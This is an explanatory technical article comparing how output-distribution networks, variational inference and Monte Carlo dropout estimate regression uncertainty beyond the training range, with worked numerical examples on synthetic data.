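# Bayesian, dropout and data-uncertainty estimates compared on synthetic regression data outside the training range

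## What is being compared, and why on invented data?

Regression is the task of estimating how a numerical output depends on an input from a finite set of examples. The usual model of the examples is

y = f(x) + noise

where x is the input, y the observed output and f a curve that nobody sees directly. The noise is a random disturbance with a fresh value at each observation. If someone measures a car's braking distance at many speeds, the points scatter around a smooth curve; f is the curve and the noise is the scatter. A neural network is a flexible formula for approximating f. It contains many adjustable numbers, its weights, and training sets them so that the network's outputs lie close to the observed ones.

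An ordinary network returns one number per input. Error bars require a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability density to every possible value of y. If that distribution is Gaussian (bell-shaped), its mean and standard deviation describe it completely. The interval within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean holds 95% of the probability. In most plots, the band around the curve is made up of these intervals at many neighbouring inputs.

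Three common ways of getting a standard deviation from a neural network differ in where they put the randomness. An output-distribution network has fixed weights and outputs the mean and variance of y at each input. Variational inference puts a probability distribution from a simple family over the weights. Monte Carlo dropout repeats each prediction many times, switching off a random set of units (the network's small computing elements) each time, and takes the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty.

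All three methods can fit the same training points well and still differ at inputs where there were no points. The training range is the interval from which the training inputs came. In the worked examples, it runs from −1 to 1, and the test input is x = 3, which is past the upper edge by the full width of the range. A prediction is in-sample if its input lies in the region the training data cover, and out-of-sample if it lies outside. A gap is an empty stretch in the middle of the training range.

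People want such error bars because a network gives an answer for any input, even where it has no relevant training data. *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016) gives the example of a physician who relies on an automated reading of a scan. If the scan resembles nothing in the training data, the reading may be a guess, and the physician would want to know that. Error bars can help people choose which data to collect next. People also want them for networks that score how good a described situation is, because a system that searches for the highest score may settle on a situation that scores highly only by mistake. Developers of language models face a version of this problem with reward models, which are trained on people's preferences to score answers. *RewardUQ* (2026) surveys attempts to penalise or discard rewards with large error bars, using methods that include ensembles, Monte Carlo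 dropout and networks that predict a variance.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the spread of outcomes at a given input that would remain even if we knew the true function. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is uncertainty about which function is true, and more data could reduce it. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) estimated both with one network and showed how to add them.

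The addition rests on the law of total variance. Let w stand for one setting of the network's weights, with predicted mean μ(x, w) and predicted noise variance σ²(x, w). If w is itself uncertain, then

total variance at x = average over w of σ²(x, w) + variance over w of μ(x, w).

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) splits uncertainty into two terms. The first, data uncertainty, is the average of the noise that each candidate network predicts, so differences between the candidates' means do not affect it. The second, model uncertainty, ignores the noise and measures only how far apart those means are.

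Suppose two curves fit the training points equally well, and each has probability one half. At x = 3, one curve predicts 2.6 and the other 3.4. For both, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, so the average noise variance is 0.3² = 0.09. Each prediction is 0.4 from their average of 3, so the variance of the predictions is 0.4² = 0.16. The total variance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The total standard deviation is therefore 0.5, not 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, because only the variances add.

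The border between the terms is less firm than the formula suggests, because it depends on what counts as an input. *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) shows this with invented data, adding a disturbance xZ and a further noise term to the curve x sin x, where Z and the noise both have standard deviation 0.3. For a predictor given only x, the noise variance is 0.09x² + 0.09, which at x = 10 means a standard deviation of about 3.0. For a predictor also given Z, the standard deviation is only 0.3. Adding Z as an input therefore removes most of the "irreducible" spread at x = 10, even though the process generating the data is the same. Gal avoids the words "reducible" and "irreducible" for a similar reason, since a better measuring instrument also reduces data uncertainty.

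A fitted noise term may not represent noise. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) studies approximations to deterministic computer simulations, where the same input always gives the same output. The fitted variance was still above zero because the approximation missed some features of the simulations, so the paper interprets it as model error.

### What each band contains

The law of total variance also shows that the three methods do not, by default, estimate the same thing. Suppose, for the sake of comparison, that variational inference and dropout both produce the two curves of the example equally often. (In practice they would usually produce different sets of curves.)

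| Method | Weights at prediction time | Term estimated | Standard deviation without added noise | Standard deviation with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-distribution network | one fixed setting | noise variance | not applicable | 0.3 |
| Variational inference | drawn from a fitted distribution | variance of the means | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one setting, with random units off | variance of the means | 0.4 | 0.5 |

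Plotting the first method's 0.3 beside the others' 0.4 compares noise with disagreement between predicted means. A fair comparison includes the noise variance in the bands of variational inference and dropout too. That variance can be a fixed value, a single fitted number or a second output of the network. Kendall and Gal combined the last of these with dropout, and so estimated both terms. The remaining difference in the table, 0.3 against 0.5, is real, because the first method uses a single setting of the weights and the variance of its means is therefore zero by construction. Kendall and Gal accordingly say that a network trained only to predict its noise does not capture model uncertainty.

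Published plots do not always treat observation noise the same way in every band. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) compared dropout with a Gaussian process (a distribution over curves) and a Bayesian neural network (a network with a probability distribution over its weights). They typically left observation noise out of the Bayesian network's band. When they raised the noise's standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.2, the other two bands widened considerably near the data, while the Bayesian network's hardly changed. Leaving out the noise probably explains part of this difference, so it can't be attributed to overconfidence alone.

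Leaving out the noise term does little harm in one case, when the noise has the same variance at every input. Adding it would then raise the total variance by the same amount everywhere, so any change in the band from one input to another must come from the model term. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) uses this simplification in its experiments. Without the noise term, the band still widens and narrows in the same places, but it is too narrow, and the scores below depend on its width.

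### Why invented data

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) note in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that the true uncertainty is usually unavailable, which makes it hard to judge an estimate of it. This is a problem with real measurements, and it is worse outside the training range because there are often no observations there at all.

With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the curve and the noise, draws training points from a limited interval, and still knows the true curve and noise outside it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a small data set from earlier work, with 20 points from y = x³ plus noise with standard deviation 3. Djupskås and colleagues used sin(4x) plus a quadratic with random coefficients, and left a gap between −0.5 and 0.5 so they could examine the gap as well as the region beyond the data.

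Knowing the truth also lets researchers check the two terms separately. Depeweg and colleagues drew 750 inputs from three clusters, centred at −4, 0 and 4, and made the noise rise and fall with x. Their estimate of model uncertainty was correctly high between the clusters, where points were scarce. Total uncertainty was a poor guide to where new data would help, because it combined the effect of scarce data with noise that more data would not remove.

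Synthetic data are also easy to regenerate. Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, generated 500 independent training sets for each of four invented problems. This let them check how often a method's interval would contain the answer if the entire experiment, including data collection, were repeated, which few laboratories could do with real measurements. However, most of these problems have only one or two inputs and simple Gaussian noise. They are easy tests, so a method that passes them may still fail on images or text.

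### Activation functions and three yardsticks

Each unit of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, called the activation function. Without activation functions, a network of any depth could represent only a straight line. The two that matter here are the rectified linear unit (ReLU) and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). ReLU returns max(z, 0), which is the sum z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

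If a unit's sum is x, then at x = 1, the edge of the training range, ReLU gives 1 and tanh gives 0.76. At x = 3 they give 3 and 0.995, and at x = 30 they give 30 and, to many decimal places, 1. The ReLU output keeps growing linearly, while the tanh output has almost stopped changing by x = 3. A ReLU network and a tanh network can therefore agree closely between −1 and 1 but differ widely at 3.

Researchers judge the three methods against each other and also against reference methods that are more exact, or at least more expensive.

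A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over whole curves, in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. If the noise is also Gaussian, an exact formula gives the updated distribution after seeing data. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Antorán, Liu and colleagues drew their toy data from a Gaussian process so that the same process could serve as ground truth.

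*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* samples a network's weights from the posterior, the distribution obtained by combining a prior distribution over the weights with the data. It simulates a particle moving over a surface defined by the posterior, and with enough running time the samples follow the exact posterior. However, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) report in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that a single sample for a modern network can take up to tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

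An *ensemble* is a handful of networks that start from different random weights and train separately on the same data. The spread of their predictions serves as an estimate of model uncertainty, and if each member also predicts a noise variance, the law of total variance combines the two. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five members as a default. Five networks trained this way are not guaranteed to differ as much as five networks sampled from the posterior would.

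### Scores

Root mean squared error grades only the predicted means: square the difference between each prediction and its outcome, average the squares and take the root. Negative log-likelihood grades the whole distribution. For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ it equals

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

and lower is better. Its second term punishes a miss more heavily the smaller σ was, and its first term charges for a large σ. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, which for 95% intervals should be about 95%.

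Suppose the outcome at x = 3 is 5, and three forecasts all have mean 3.

| Predicted standard deviation | Error of the mean | Negative log-likelihood | 95% interval | Contains the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8.23 | 2.02 to 3.98 | no |
| 2 | 2 | 2.11 | −0.92 to 6.92 | yes |
| 20 | 2 | 3.92 | −36.2 to 42.2 | yes |

These forecasts all have the same root mean squared error, but the middle one has the best negative log-likelihood. A standard deviation four times too small worsens that score by 6.1 points, while one ten times too large worsens it by 1.8. Out of sample, where errors can be many times the noise level, a few overconfident predictions can therefore dominate the average. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls negative log-likelihood a strictly proper score. Only the true distribution achieves the best value on average over outcomes, so a forecaster gains nothing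 by inflating or shrinking the error bars.

Coverage lacks this protection, because a forecaster can get perfect coverage by always giving the interval from minus infinity to plus infinity, as *QuantSightBench* (2026) points out. Averaging coverage over all inputs can also hide poor out-of-sample coverage. If 90 in-sample intervals all contain their outcomes but only 5 of 10 out-of-sample intervals do, overall coverage is still 95%. Staber and Da Veiga therefore also computed coverage at each fixed input, across their repeated training sets.

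A proper score measures how well a method predicts, but not how well it approximates the Bayesian posterior. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) fitted networks to data from a cubic curve, with no training points between −1 and 1. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a wide band in this gap. An approximation that needs less computation gave the same mean and a far narrower band, yet got the better negative log-likelihood, 0.25 against 0.42, because the true curve happened to lie within the narrow band. Judging methods against the true curve can therefore rank them in the opposite order from judging them against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

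## What does a network that predicts its own noise level report outside the training range?

An output-distribution network takes the least computation of the three methods to run, because it has one setting of the weights and needs one pass per prediction. David Nix and Andreas Weigend described the design in 1994, in *Estimating the Mean and Variance of the Target Probability Distribution*. The network outputs the mean μ(x) and the variance v(x) = σ²(x). A variance has to be positive, but a network's raw output can be any number, so the raw output is commonly treated as the logarithm of the variance and exponentiated.

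### The loss and what minimises it

Nobody gives the network examples of correct variances. The training data contain only inputs and outcomes, and the variance output has to get its values from the errors of the mean. It does so through the negative log-likelihood, which here serves as the training loss as well as a score. Without its constant, the contribution of one training point is

L = ½ log v(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2v(x)).

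Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the sum of these terms. The steps depend on two derivatives:

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / v

∂L/∂v = (v − (y − μ)²) / (2v²)

The first moves the mean towards the outcome, with a force that shrinks as v grows. The second is zero when v equals the squared error. If the squared error is larger than v, the step raises v, and if it is smaller, the step lowers v. When there are many outcomes at the same input, these steps balance at

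best v(x) = average of (y − μ(x))² = noise variance + (f(x) − μ(x))².

If the mean is right, the last term is zero and the best variance is the true noise variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the mean is off by 0.4, the best variance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so the network should output a standard deviation of 0.5. That accurately describes how far outcomes fall from the prediction, but it isn't an estimate of the noise. The same formula explains why the fitted variance stayed above zero in the deterministic computer simulations described earlier.

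### Noise that varies with x

In-sample, the method can follow noise that changes with the input, which a single fitted noise level cannot do. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) introduced a toy test for this that later papers have reused. It has 500 inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, and its outcomes follow the formula from the wind-power example, x sin x plus noise that grows with x.

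Results on this test conflict. Detlefsen and colleagues found that a plain output-distribution network fitted the mean almost perfectly but substantially underestimated the noise. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) reports well-calibrated noise estimates inside the training range from the same loss. The networks it shows are those that scored best on separate validation data. This probably explains part of the difference, because choosing networks that way excludes those with variances that are too small.

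Detlefsen and colleagues also used real daily maximum temperatures, where the spread for each calendar day is known from more than 130 years of records. The plain network again severely underestimated the variance, while an ensemble of five such networks came close to the best result.

### A poor mean that the variance covers up

In a region that the network has not yet fitted, errors are large, so the predicted variance rises to match them. The larger variance then shrinks the gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted mean, and the region may stay unfitted.

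Seitzer and colleagues showed this on a curve that should be easy to fit, 0.4 sin(2πx) with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error alone reached the best possible fit in about 10⁵ updates. A network trained on the negative log-likelihood was still stuck after 10⁷ updates. It fit part of the curve well, but on the rest it predicted a nearly straight line with a wide band around it. The researchers tried a range of optimisers, but none brought the root mean squared error below 0.1, compared with an ideal of 0.01 and about 0.28 for a flat line at zero.

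Their remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by v^β and treats that factor as a constant when taking derivatives. The force on the mean becomes (μ − y) / v^(1−β). Take two points whose variance outputs have already adjusted to their squared errors, one with an error of 0.4 and the other with an error of 0.01:

| β | Force at the point with error 0.4 | Force at the point with error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
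| 0 (ordinary loss) | 2.5 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (same as squared error) | 0.4 | 0.01 |

Under the ordinary loss, the point that needs the least correction has forty times the influence on training. Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with β = 0.5. In a simulation of an agent pushing an object along a line, this cut the root mean squared error from 0.019 to 0.006. The ordinary loss had neglected the points with the most important physical interactions. But the remedy is only partial. On 12 standard benchmark data sets, β-NLL at 0.5 had the lowest error or statistically tied for it on seven, while networks trained on squared error alone did so on all 12.

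Work from 2026 still treats the problem as unsolved. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) derives the same suppression of the mean for data with some rare outcomes. *CAAL* (2026) uses β-NLL and a loss called Faithful as baselines on atmospheric data. Faithful trains the mean on squared error and stops the variance part of the loss from changing the layers that the two outputs share.

*Halo* (2026) reports the opposite effect in forecasting, where learning the variance improved the point forecasts. The two findings are compatible because both follow from dividing by v, which weakens the gradient on the mean whatever the reason v is large. If the outcomes are noisy, a weaker gradient is desirable because noisy points carry less information about the curve, but if the network has not fitted the region yet, it slows the fitting.

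The trap also doesn't affect every network. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) generally did not find it in experiments with larger models. Many existing training methods did well there, provided that training continued until the mean had converged and held-out data was then used to correct the scale of the variance. Longer training, even up to 10⁷ updates, would not have fixed the fit to the sine curve, so the severity seems to depend on the network and the data.

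### Variance that collapses on memorised points

The second fault, nearly the reverse of the first, is that once the network fits a training point exactly, training can keep lowering the loss there just by shrinking the predicted variance v. A network with enough weights can fit a point this way, noise included. The squared error is then zero and the loss is ½ log v, the logarithm of the standard deviation. This is −2.3 at a standard deviation of 0.1, −4.6 at 0.01 and −6.9 at 0.001, and it has no lower limit.

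Underestimating the noise can raise the loss on new data far more than it lowers the training loss. Suppose the true noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the network predicts 0.001, and a new outcome at the same input is a typical 0.1 away from the predicted value. The second term of the loss is then 0.01 / 0.000002 = 5,000. Lowering the predicted standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.001 had reduced the training loss by less than 5.

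In *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) proved that the loss has no finite minimum in an idealised version of the problem. A natural remedy is regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the fitted functions smooth. They showed that penalising only the mean or only the variance still leaves the loss without a lower bound, so both outputs need a penalty.

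The result is sensitive to the balance between the penalties. If the mean is too flexible, it passes through the data points and the predicted variance collapses. A mean that is too stiff goes flat, and all the variation in the data is then counted as noise. Wong-Toi and colleagues found sharp transitions between these outcomes as the penalties changed, with a fairly narrow stable region in between, and large differences between repeated runs. Their theory reduces the search for good penalties from two dimensions to one.

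Jordahn and colleagues avoid that search, which they consider impractical for large models. They train the mean first, freeze it, and then fit the variance on held-out points. The mean was not fitted to these points, so its errors there are realistic and the variance cannot collapse. Nix and Weigend, working with much smaller networks, had already argued for using held-out data.

A network trained only for the mean may still discard information that the variance depends on. In an example from Jordahn and colleagues, the mean depends on one input and the noise on another, so the network can fit the mean without keeping the second input. They therefore also connect the variance output to the network's intermediate layers, which retain more of that information. In tests on molecules, this gave a negative log-likelihood of −3.46 for one energy, against −2.93 for a network trained on both outputs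 at once, and it also predicted the mean slightly better. For another property, the joint network did better on both measures, although the results for the frozen mean varied a lot between runs.

### Past the last training point

All of these remedies change how the loss treats inputs inside the training range. β-NLL reweights training points, and held-out points normally come from the same range. The loss is a sum over observed inputs, so none of the remedies adds a term at x = 3. Training affects the predicted variance there only through weights that also affect the network's output somewhere inside the range.

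A small example shows how much freedom this leaves. Each ReLU unit contributes a straight line with one kink, at the point where its sum crosses zero. A log variance built from such units is therefore made of straight pieces, and beyond the last kink it is a single straight line. Let the standard deviation be 0.1 throughout the training range from −1 to 1, so that the log variance is −4.6 there, and add one unit with its kink at the upper edge:

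log v(x) = −4.6 + c · max(0, x − 1).

The added unit outputs zero at every training input, so the training loss does not depend on c, and training on the likelihood alone leaves c at its random starting value. The last column below shows the score for each choice of c on an outcome at x = 3 that is 0.5 away from the predicted mean.

| Slope c beyond the edge | Standard deviation at x = 1 | Standard deviation at x = 3 | Negative log-likelihood at x = 3 |
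|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 11.1 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.037 | 90.0 |

These three networks are identical inside the training range. Outside it, the predicted noise grows with distance from the data in one network, stays constant in another, and shrinks in the third. A penalty on the weights would push c to zero, which gives the middle row. This happens because the penalty favors small weights, not because the noise at x = 3 is known to be 0.1.

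The function that keeps the variance positive also affects the predicted noise level outside the training range. Some networks use the softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), instead of the exponential. It behaves like the exponential when z is very negative and like z itself when z is large. With the slope of +1, both functions give a standard deviation of about 0.27 at x = 3, but at x = 11 the exponential gives 14.8 and the softplus 2.3. Training points between −1 and 1 can't usefully distinguish the two functions because their outputs are nearly identical there.

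In practice the last kink is often inside the training range, so the data do influence the slope at the edge. Even then, the predicted standard deviation can be far too small for the actual error. Suppose a ReLU network matches the toy curve x sin x and its noise perfectly up to x = 10, then continues in a straight line from there. At x = 12, it outputs a standard deviation of 3.7, which is almost right if the noise formula still holds there, since the true value would be 3.6. But the predicted mean is −23.3 and the true curve is at −6.4, an error of 17, or 4.6 predicted standard deviations. The variance output extrapolates the noise but does not account for the error in the mean, because the mean had no such error in the training range for the network to learn from.

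Detlefsen and colleagues observed on the toy test that the predicted variance did not rise outside the data, even though the mean predictions were poor there. In *Regression Prior Networks* (2020), Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues trained ten ReLU networks on inputs between −10 and 10, with noise that was largest near zero. They used the law of total variance to split the ensemble's uncertainty into the disagreement between the means and the average of the predicted noise variances. The disagreement was small inside the range and large outside. The average noise variance followed the true noise inside the range and had, in their words, "undefined behavior out-of-domain".

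A result like the one in the bottom row of the table also appears in real data. Malinin and colleagues trained a single output-distribution network to estimate distances in road photographs, then tested it on pictures of bedrooms. They measured how often an unfamiliar picture got a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.02, so it nearly always gave the bedrooms lower uncertainty. An ensemble of five scored 0.03 on total variance. The networks predicted that everything in the bedroom pictures was very close to the camera, and their variances shrank along with the predicted distances. When the training pictures were of indoor scenes instead, the single network scored 0.69 on the same bedrooms, so whether it gave them higher or lower uncertainty depended on the training set.

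### Building in an outside level

If the data leave the outside variance open, the designer can fix it. Detlefsen and colleagues did this in the architecture. They place a set of representative points among the training inputs and let δ be the distance from a new input to the nearest of them. The variance is then a weighted average,

v(x) = (1 − ν(δ)) · v_network(x) + ν(δ) · η

where η is a level set in advance and ν is an S-shaped function that rises from about 0.001 at δ = 0 to 1 far away. Whatever the network's own variance output does, moderate or small values of it stop mattering once ν is close to 1.

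How soon that happens depends on a width parameter γ, since ν(δ) is the logistic function of δ/γ − 6.9. Suppose the nearest representative point in the shared example is at the edge, x = 1, so δ = 2 at the test input, x = 3. Let the network's own standard deviation be 0.1 and η be 1. With γ = 1.5, the value at which Detlefsen and colleagues start training, ν is 0.004 and the standard deviation at the test input is 0.12. With γ = 0.2, ν is 0.96 and the standard deviation is 0.98. The method pushes γ towards small values during training, which makes the second case more likely, but the distance at which the standard deviation rises is still as much a design decision as a finding.

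On the toy test, the full method was the only one of six to follow the growing noise, avoid underestimating it inside the training range, and give high variance outside it. The other five were a Gaussian process, a plain output-distribution network, a Bayesian network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble. The formula guarantees high variance outside the range, so that part of the result confirms that the mechanism works but is little evidence that the level was right. The method also had the best likelihood on 10 of 13 benchmark data sets. Most of that gain came from two other parts of the method, a way of choosing neighbouring points for each training step and a distribution over the variance instead of a single value.

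The construction assumes that the representative points cover the data and that straight-line distance is a good measure of unfamiliarity. Detlefsen and colleagues warn that such distances are often unreliable when there are many input variables. For example, two photographs of the same street can differ in nearly every pixel, so they can be far apart by this measure.

### Training where there are no data

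The other approach is to add the missing terms to the loss. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022) does this by generating artificial inputs, called pseudo-inputs, just outside the data. The method estimates the density of the training inputs, then creates pseudo-inputs by starting from the training inputs and moving step by step towards lower density. The pseudo-inputs need no outcomes, because the loss at each one contains only a penalty for the distance between the network's distribution over the noise level and a prior distribution that the designer has chosen.

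The method trains the mean first and only then trains the variance part on both real and artificial inputs, so the artificial inputs cannot distort the mean. Segonne and colleagues show that the mean got worse under an earlier method, which places a prior on the predictions at the artificial inputs and trains the mean and the uncertainty together.

Without pseudo-inputs, the network's variance output levelled off at an arbitrary value outside the training range. With them, it rose to the chosen level, and on the toy test it still captured the growing noise within the training range. Applying the same prior only at the training inputs was not enough. *Variational Inference on the Final-Layer Output of Neural Networks* (Wei and Khardon, 2023) also places a prior on a network's outputs, but its penalty is a sum over training points, so it constrains the output at x = 3 no more than the ordinary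 loss does.

Segonne and colleagues found that pseudo-inputs close to the data were enough to control the variance further out, and worked better than distant ones. On a white wine data set, the average mismatch with the prior outside the data was 1.72 without pseudo-inputs, 0.94 with distant ones and 0.07 with near ones. The loss itself does not guarantee this result, which they found in networks that used a smoother relative of ReLU. With plain ReLU units, the log variance could rise in a straight line, taking the standard deviation from 0.1 at x = 1 to the chosen level of 1 at a pseudo-input at x = 1.3. If it continued along that line, the standard deviation would be about 460,000 at x = 3. Only another kink or pseudo-input would stop the rise.

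The approach also depends on the density estimate, since a poor one can put pseudo-inputs where real inputs occur, so Segonne and colleagues warn against using the method as a black box. The method also gives up some likelihood. They compared nine methods on 12 benchmark data sets and on copies of these with a gap cut into the training data. Their method had the best average likelihood in two of the 24 tests, and the same method without pseudo-inputs had the best in five. They accept this in exchange for safer estimates.

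Malinin and colleagues chose the outside inputs by hand. For the network trained on road pictures, they used photographs of indoor scenes as unfamiliar examples, with a penalty that pulled the output towards a broad prior. The score on the bedrooms rose from 0.02 to 0.999, but bedrooms are also indoor scenes, so the test pictures were much like those the network had been trained to treat as unfamiliar. When indoor scenes were the training data and road pictures were the unfamiliar examples, the score on the bedrooms was 0.80.

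## How does variational inference turn uncertainty about weights into error bars?

Unlike an output-distribution network, Bayesian regression combines predictions from many settings of the weights. Each setting counts according to how well it fits the data and how probable it is under a prior. The error band is wide wherever the plausible settings predict different values.

### An exact case: a line through the origin

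A simple example is the model f(x) = wx, whose only weight is the slope w. The prior on w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. There are 20 training inputs between −1 and 1, and their squares add up to 6.67.

The calculation is easiest in terms of precision, which is one over the variance. For Gaussians, the precision from the prior and the precision from the data add:

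posterior precision of w = 1 + 6.67 / 0.1² = 668

The posterior standard deviation of w is therefore 1/√668 = 0.0387. The prediction is w times x, so its standard deviation is 0.039 at the edge of the training range and 3 × 0.0387 = 0.116 at x = 3. Adding the observation noise raises the standard deviation at x = 3 to 0.153.

With 100 times as much data from the same range, the standard deviation at x = 3 falls to 0.012, although none of the data are near x = 3. This certainty comes from the assumption that f is a straight line. If the true curve were sin x, the best line would have a slope of about 0.90 and would miss the curve by at most 0.06 within the training range, which is less than the noise. At x = 3, it would predict 2.71 instead of the true 0.14, an error of 22 posterior standard deviations with the original data. The Bayesian calculation is exact in both cases, but it only covers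 uncertainty among the functions that the model allows.

### Why a network needs an approximation

For the line, the prediction is proportional to w, so the log posterior is quadratic in w and the posterior is Gaussian. In a network, the contribution of an early-layer weight passes through an activation function and later weights then multiply the result, so the posterior no longer has a standard form.

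The posterior also has many peaks. Swapping two hidden units and their weights leaves the function unchanged. Flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit also leaves it unchanged. A network with one layer of 50 tanh units therefore has about 10⁷⁹ equivalent versions of every good setting of the weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can sample from such a posterior, but it requires the heavy computation described earlier. Variational inference replaces the problem with one that ordinary training methods can solve.

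### The variational objective

Variational inference searches a simple family of distributions over the weights for the member q closest to the posterior p. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ p), measures how far q is from p. It is the average of log q(w) − log p(w) over weights w drawn from q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Nobody can compute the posterior directly, but its logarithm is the log prior plus the log likelihood plus an unknown constant. Substituting this into the divergence gives

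KL(q ‖ posterior) = KL(q ‖ prior) − average over q of log P(data | w) + constant.

The constant does not depend on q, so it does not affect which q is best. The remaining two terms make up the variational objective. The first penalises moving q away from the prior. The second measures fit, and with Gaussian noise it is the average squared error divided by twice the noise variance. Many papers instead maximise the negative of this objective, which is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO).

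The usual family is mean-field, in which each weight has its own Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, independent of the others. If the prior on each weight is N(0, 1), the charge for one weight is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

This term is zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1 and rises without limit as σ approaches zero, so it penalizes certainty about a weight. For the line, the part of the objective that depends on σ is ½(σ² − log σ²) + 333σ², where the last term is the extra squared error from variation in the slope. The minimum is at 1/σ² = 668, which matches the exact answer because, with a single weight, the true posterior is in the approximating family.

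### Bayes by Backprop

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, turned this objective into a training method that needs little more than the usual gradients. They called it Bayes by Backprop. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a random number ε from N(0, 1) for every weight.
2. Form the weights w = μ + σε.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute the cost log q(w) − log P(w) − log P(data | w), where P(w) is the prior density.
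4. Change every μ and σ by a small step that lowers this cost.

The second step separates the randomness, which has no adjustable parameters, from μ and σ, so the loss is differentiable with respect to both. In practice, the network stores a number ρ for each weight and computes σ as softplus(ρ), which keeps σ positive.

The line shows what these updates do. Suppose the true slope is 1, the current values are μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, and the outcomes happen to lie exactly on the line. Two draws of ε give these derivatives:

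| ε | Slope w | Derivative with respect to μ | Derivative with respect to σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | −199 | −204 |
| −1 | 0.3 | −466 | +461 |
| Average | | −333 | +129 |

Each update moves a parameter against its derivative, so both draws raise μ towards 1. The first draw would also raise σ, because a larger σ would have brought its sampled slope closer to the true value, but the second draw lowers σ by more, so σ shrinks on average. The gradient from a single draw is noisy, but its expected value is the true gradient of the objective.

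After training, the user draws many sets of weights from q, runs the network once with each, and takes the spread of the outputs as the model uncertainty. The method doubles the number of values to train, since every weight has a mean and a spread. Blundell and colleagues found that each training iteration took about twice as long as with dropout.

### The regression test

To test the method on regression, Blundell and colleagues generated data from

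y = x + 0.3 sin(2π(x + ε)) + 0.3 sin(4π(x + ε)) + ε

where ε is a random disturbance drawn from N(0, 0.02). The disturbance also appears inside the sines, so the data uncertainty varies along the curve. A small disturbance has 6.7 times its own size in y at x = 0, but only 2.8 times at x = 0.25.

The experiment compared a network trained with Bayes by Backprop to one trained in the ordinary way, using plots of the median prediction and the interquartile range (the middle half of the predictions). Where there were no data, the ordinary network's variance fell to zero around one arbitrary continuation of the curve. The interquartile range for Bayes by Backprop widened there because different draws of the weights continued the curve differently.

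The evidence for this result is a single plot, though later work often cites it as showing that variational inference widens error bars away from the data. There is no score for the regions without data and no comparison with a more exact method, so we can't judge whether the band was wide enough. The plot shows an interquartile band, which is only about a third as wide as a 95% band, so readers can't compare its width by eye with most other published plots.

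### What independence between weights costs

A second worked example has two weights, which is enough for the mean-field family to miss the exact posterior. Let

f(x) = w₁x + w₂h(x)

where h(x) = x inside the training range and h(x) = x + (x − 1) beyond x = 1. The second feature thus contains a ReLU unit with its kink at the upper edge, like the one in the variance example earlier. The prior on each weight is N(0, 1), and the 20 training points are the same as before.

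Inside the training range, f(x) = (w₁ + w₂)x, so the data determine the sum of the weights and say nothing about their difference. The precision matrix, which generalises precision to several weights, is

| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **w₁** | 668 | 667 |
| **w₂** | 667 | 668 |

Inverting the whole matrix gives the exact posterior. The sum w₁ + w₂ has a variance of 0.0015, while the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its prior variance of 2. At x = 1 the prediction is the sum, with a standard deviation of √0.0015 = 0.039. At x = 3 the features are 3 and 5, and the prediction is

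3w₁ + 5w₂ = 4(w₁ + w₂) − (w₁ − w₂).

Its variance is 16 × 0.0015 + 2 = 2.02, and its standard deviation is 1.42. The exact posterior gives narrow error bars at the data and very wide ones beyond them, because w₂ controls a bend in a region with no training points.

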